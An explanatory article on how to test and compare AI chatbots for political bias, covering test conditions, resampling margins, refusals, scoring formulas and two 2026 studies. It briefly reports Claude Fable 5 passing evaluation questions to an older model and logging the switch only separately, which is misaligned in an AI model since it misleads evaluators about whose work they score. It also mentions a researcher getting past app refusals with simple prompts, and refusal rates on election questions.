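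Shifts that nobody asked for are more informative about a product. For example, a chatbot that knows one user is a historian and another runs a business might give them different accounts of the same tax, though neither told it to play a role. The 200,000 personas don't test this because they assigned an identity to the model, not to the user. A direct test would keep the request the same and change only what the user says about themselves, just as paired prompts change only the political side. The tester could then check whether the model adapts, and whether it adapts equally for users on both sides.

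## How can different models be compared?

A comparison between models is sound if they all answer the same items under the same conditions and the tester counts refusals as well as answers. If the conditions differ, a gap between two scores may come from the setup rather than the models, since a change of wording or language can reverse which of two models scores higher.

### What has to be the same for every model?

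The conditions that matter most are the model version, the system prompt, the reasoning setting, web search, the number of runs, and whether the test uses the consumer product or the programming interface (API) that developers use to connect a model to their own software.

In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races in the US midterms, three times per race. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the prompt told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when the models chose between the two main parties, GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time.

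These results came through the API with web search on. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that the API doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, adds that Parikh later got around the apps' refusals with simple prompts and got largely the same recommendations. The refusals therefore hid the preference without removing it, but a user who asks directly still gets a refusal. A tester has to decide whether to compare the models' underlying preferences or the responses users normally see.

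Search matters because a model trained before election day has to look up current facts about a race. In the Convovo test, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers. But *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), which traced what five models read about the 2026 Senate races, found that Grok favored the New York Times, so the sources may depend on the question. Stanford APARC, an Asia-Pacific research center, describes a test from Japan's 2026 election in which five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could access, so a score obtained with search on partly measures what the model can find on the web.

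In another version of its test, Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok now refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which one caused the refusals.

A chatbot's name is not enough to identify a model. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall writes that Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025, a year before Grok 4.7 chose Republicans. Even a version number can mislead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when evaluators gave Claude Fable 5 science questions, it passed some to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log. A tester who read only the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

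Testers cannot control every condition. Convovo wrote no system prompt, but every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (pieces of words) that the researchers could report but not see or remove.

### Why don't 100 runs replace 100 items?

Repeating an item shows how consistently the model answers that item, not how it would answer others. Suppose a model picks the left option in 90% of runs on half of all possible items and in 30% of runs on the other half, so its average is 60%. A tester who chooses one item from the first half and runs it 100 times will get about 90%, with an apparent margin of error of six points.

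If a model's true score is 60%, a test that runs 100 randomly chosen items once each will give a result within about ten points of that score 95% of the time. Running each item ten times reduces the margin to about six points. Further runs help little, so the tester needs more items to reduce it further.

Testers can estimate the margin by resampling items, which statisticians call bootstrapping:

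1. Draw 100 items at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the model's score on the drawn items, keeping all the runs of an item together.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling single answers instead of items would treat 100 runs of one item as 100 independent pieces of evidence, making the range far too narrow. Resampling items also can't make a three-item test reliable, because it can't estimate how different a fourth item would have been.

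To compare two models, the tester should use the same drawn items for both and record the difference between their scores. Items that push both models left then cancel out. If the scores of each model have a standard deviation of 0.5 across 100 items and the two models' scores correlate at 0.8, the margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.5² + 0.5² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.5²) / √100 ≈ 0.06.

Without the pairing it would be 0.14. A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the study of the 2026 Swedish election, the positions of five of the six models had an average correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with those of the other models, and Grok's had an average of 0.63.

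Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, reports that 16 leading models took a test dozens of times, and that reordering and rewording the questions hardly changed the results. This makes a comparison on this test more trustworthy, but a different set of questions might still put the models in a different order, so repeatable results don't remove the need for more items.

### What do refusals do to a comparison?

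Suppose a test has 100 pairs of opposed statements. Model A answers 40 pairs and picks the left-leaning statement in 30 of them. Model B answers all 100 and picks the left-leaning statement in 65. Model A looks further left because it picked left in 75% of its answers, compared with 65% for Model B.

But the 60 pairs that A refused could have gone either way. If it would have picked right in all of them, its left share would be 30%, and if it would have picked left in all of them, 90%:

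lowest share = left answers / all pairs

highest share = (left answers + refusals) / all pairs.

B's 65% is inside that range, so the tester can't tell from the data which model leans further left. A would match B if it picked left in 35 of the 60 missing pairs (58%). The tester can also compare the models fairly on the 40 pairs that both answered, but the result applies only to those pairs, and a model may refuse the topics on which it would lean most.

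The same calculation works for the Convovo test, where each model gave 1,437 answers. These counts follow from the published data:

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |

The 97% and 92% figures leave out refusals and votes for other candidates. Including those responses puts GPT's Democratic share between 75% and 97% and Grok's between 6% and 32%, depending on how they are counted. The ranges don't overlap, so the two models lean in opposite directions on this question in either case, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

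Convovo's summary for each race leaves out some refusals. It records the candidate the model named most often, and records a refusal only if the model refused all three times. A race with two refusals and one answer naming a Democrat therefore counts as a Democratic pick.

Testers also need to define a refusal. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* notes that refusals of political requests take many forms, and a vague paragraph could count as a refusal in one test and as a neutral answer in another.

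### Scoring direction and consistency together

In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate steady leanings from unsteady ones in 43 models released between April 2023 and September 2024. They took questions from two US opinion surveys and asked each one ten times, varying the order of the options. They then sorted the answers on four polarized topics, such as abortion and immigration, into pro-Democratic, pro-Republican and neutral.

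A model's direction is its share of Democratic answers minus its share of Republican ones. The researchers then multiply this by a measure of consistency based on entropy, which is 0 if all answers fall into one category and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 if they are spread evenly over the three:

score = direction × (1 − entropy / log₂ 3), where entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

and p is the share of answers in each category. The score runs from −1 (always Republican) to +1 (always Democratic).

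The formula can score a model that never gives a Republican answer as less Democratic than one that sometimes does. A model with eight Democratic and two Republican answers has a direction of 0.6, an entropy of 0.72 and a score of 0.33. A model with six Democratic and four neutral answers has the same direction, but an entropy of 0.97 and a score of only 0.23. This happens because the formula treats a mixture of Democratic and neutral answers as no more coherent than a mixture of opposites. A score of 0 also does not distinguish neutrality from inconsistency, as the researchers acknowledge. Publishing direction and consistency as separate numbers is more informative.

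Peng and colleagues classify 10 of the 41 models with enough valid answers as left-leaning (scores above 0.4), 19 as center-left (0 to 0.4), and 12 as center-right (−0.4 to 0). The average score was 0.23. They have no category for neutral models, so a score of −0.01 counts as center-right and 0.01 as center-left.

Refusals make the ranking uncertain. On average, the models gave valid answers 66% of the time, with a rate of 76% for open models and 45% for closed ones. When a model gave no valid answer, the researchers tried another prompt designed to overcome refusals, and if that failed, they treated the answer as missing. Claude 3 Sonnet's maximum score of 1.00 therefore describes only the answers it gave. A model's political direction was not significantly linked to its openness or region, or, among open models, to its size.

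Peng and colleagues also grouped 34 of the models by their "engagement" with five less polarized subjects. They named the groups "balanced progressives" (9 models), "highly concerned about misinformation" (11), "low engagement on global issues" (9) and "social justice oriented" (5). On climate change, for example, a model scores 1 if it expresses no concern and 5 if it expresses strong concern, so a model that plainly answers that climate change is not a problem still counts as disengaged. The groups therefore partly reflect opinions. They overlap with political direction (p = 0.042), but this result is fragile because the 34 models are spread over 12 combinations of group and direction.

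### Two tests in 2026 with different verdicts

In June 2026 the Washington Post concluded that chatbots have clear political leanings, mostly to the left. In October a team led by Chalmers University of Technology announced that most models stay near the middle of Swedish politics.

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes the Post's test of six models. The Post used the API to ask them questions from the 2025 survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Post also asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model sort those answers. That model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases, and the shares stayed relatively stable.

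The Swedish researchers had six models write texts in Swedish about 107 policy proposals, such as an aviation tax. The 77 writing tasks and the neutral, positive and negative framings from *IssueBench* produced about 148,000 texts, which Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted from "only pro" to "only con". The researchers had prepared 540 texts for people to check but had not finished checking them when they published.

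The table combines the Post's results, as listed in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, with the Swedish results for neutral framings:

| Company | Model in the Post's test | Only left-leaning arguments | Model in the Swedish test | Proposals with mostly neutral texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 80% | GPT Chat Latest | 77 of 107 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 70% | V4 Pro | 11 |
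| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 40% | Grok 4.3 | 9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in one test and the most balanced in the other. Only DeepSeek and xAI had the same model version in both tests, so the change of version may explain part of OpenAI's result, though several other differences could matter as much.

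A 30-word limit leaves about 15 words for each side. A model that would give three arguments for each side in a full page may keep only the one it ranks first. The 2025 survey used the same instructions with a longer limit, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. But the 30-word limit doesn't force a model to take sides, since Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both in 93% of its answers. Asking the same models the same questions at both lengths would measure the limit's effect.

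A model's measured leaning can depend on the task. The Post asked models what should happen, while many Swedish prompts asked for a text about a proposal, sometimes a manifesto or an argumentative essay, which encourages models to argue in favor. Most of DeepSeek's texts were one-sided in favor on 38 proposals, and most of Grok's were on 50. No model wrote mostly against any proposal. The proposals include both a wealth tax and lower taxes, so a model that argues for whatever the user names ends up in the middle. This response bias could make DeepSeek look centrist in Sweden even though 70% of its answers in the Post's test were purely left-leaning. Task effects also appear within one country. *Invisible coalition partner* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models' leftward lean on abstract Swiss questionnaires didn't carry over to real referendum proposals.

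Whether an answer counts as left-wing can depend on the country. The Post scored answers against the American left and right. GPT-5.5 endorsed a single-payer health system, which is a left-wing position in the United States. The Swedish researchers point out that Sweden is generally further left on taxes and welfare, so similar views may be closer to the center there.

**Neutral point.** The Post counted an answer as balanced if it contained both sides. The Swedish study measured the average distance between a model and each party on a scale from −2 to +2. Parties always agree or disagree, so their positions are −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every proposal and be between 1 and 2 points from every party. It would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever those positions were. All the published distances are between 1.45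 and 1.92, so they can't distinguish a model with centrist views from one that takes no side.

The conclusion also depends on which results researchers emphasize. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) emphasizes that most of the models were centrist, although all six were numerically closest to the center-left Social Democrats, by margins that were not statistically significant.

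### Which comparisons remain sound?

It is safest to compare models within one test. The Post's percentages match a set of 30 questions, so GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on 24 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2. That gap is far too large to come from the choice of questions. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek differ by only three questions, and Claude and Grok by one, so the order within each pair could easily change with a different set of 30. The finding about GPT-5.5 and Gemini holds for 30-word answers to American questions through the API. OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and OpenAI's own test had found its models close to objective on neutral questions.

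Absolute figures from the two tests are not comparable, because 80% of answers and 77 of 107 proposals measure different things. A model's position relative to others is a better candidate, provided the version is the same. Grok 4.3 passes this test. It gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, including a purely right-leaning one on trans rights, though it still gave left-leaning ones more often. In Sweden it differed from the other five in the same direction. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), it compares with them as follows:

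| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and school staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Make prison sentences possible for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |

Grok opposed the third legal gender and supported the repeal, so a habit of supporting every proposal can't explain this pattern. Two tests that differ in length, task, country and scoring therefore both place Grok 4.3 to the right of its competitors on such issues. They differ on whether it is right-wing, because that depends on the neutral point.

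### What should a comparison report?

Readers can judge a comparison if it includes:

- the dated version of each model, and whether another model answered any of the items
- the date, the route (app or API), the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the length limit and whether search was on
- the full list of items, the language and the number of runs per item
- separate counts of answers for each side, balanced answers, refusals and blanks (in the Swedish study, 7% of DeepSeek's answers came back blank, nearly all after reaching the length limit)
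- a margin of error from resampling items, both for each model and for the difference between models
- the neutral point, who or what classified the answers, and how often people agreed with those labels.
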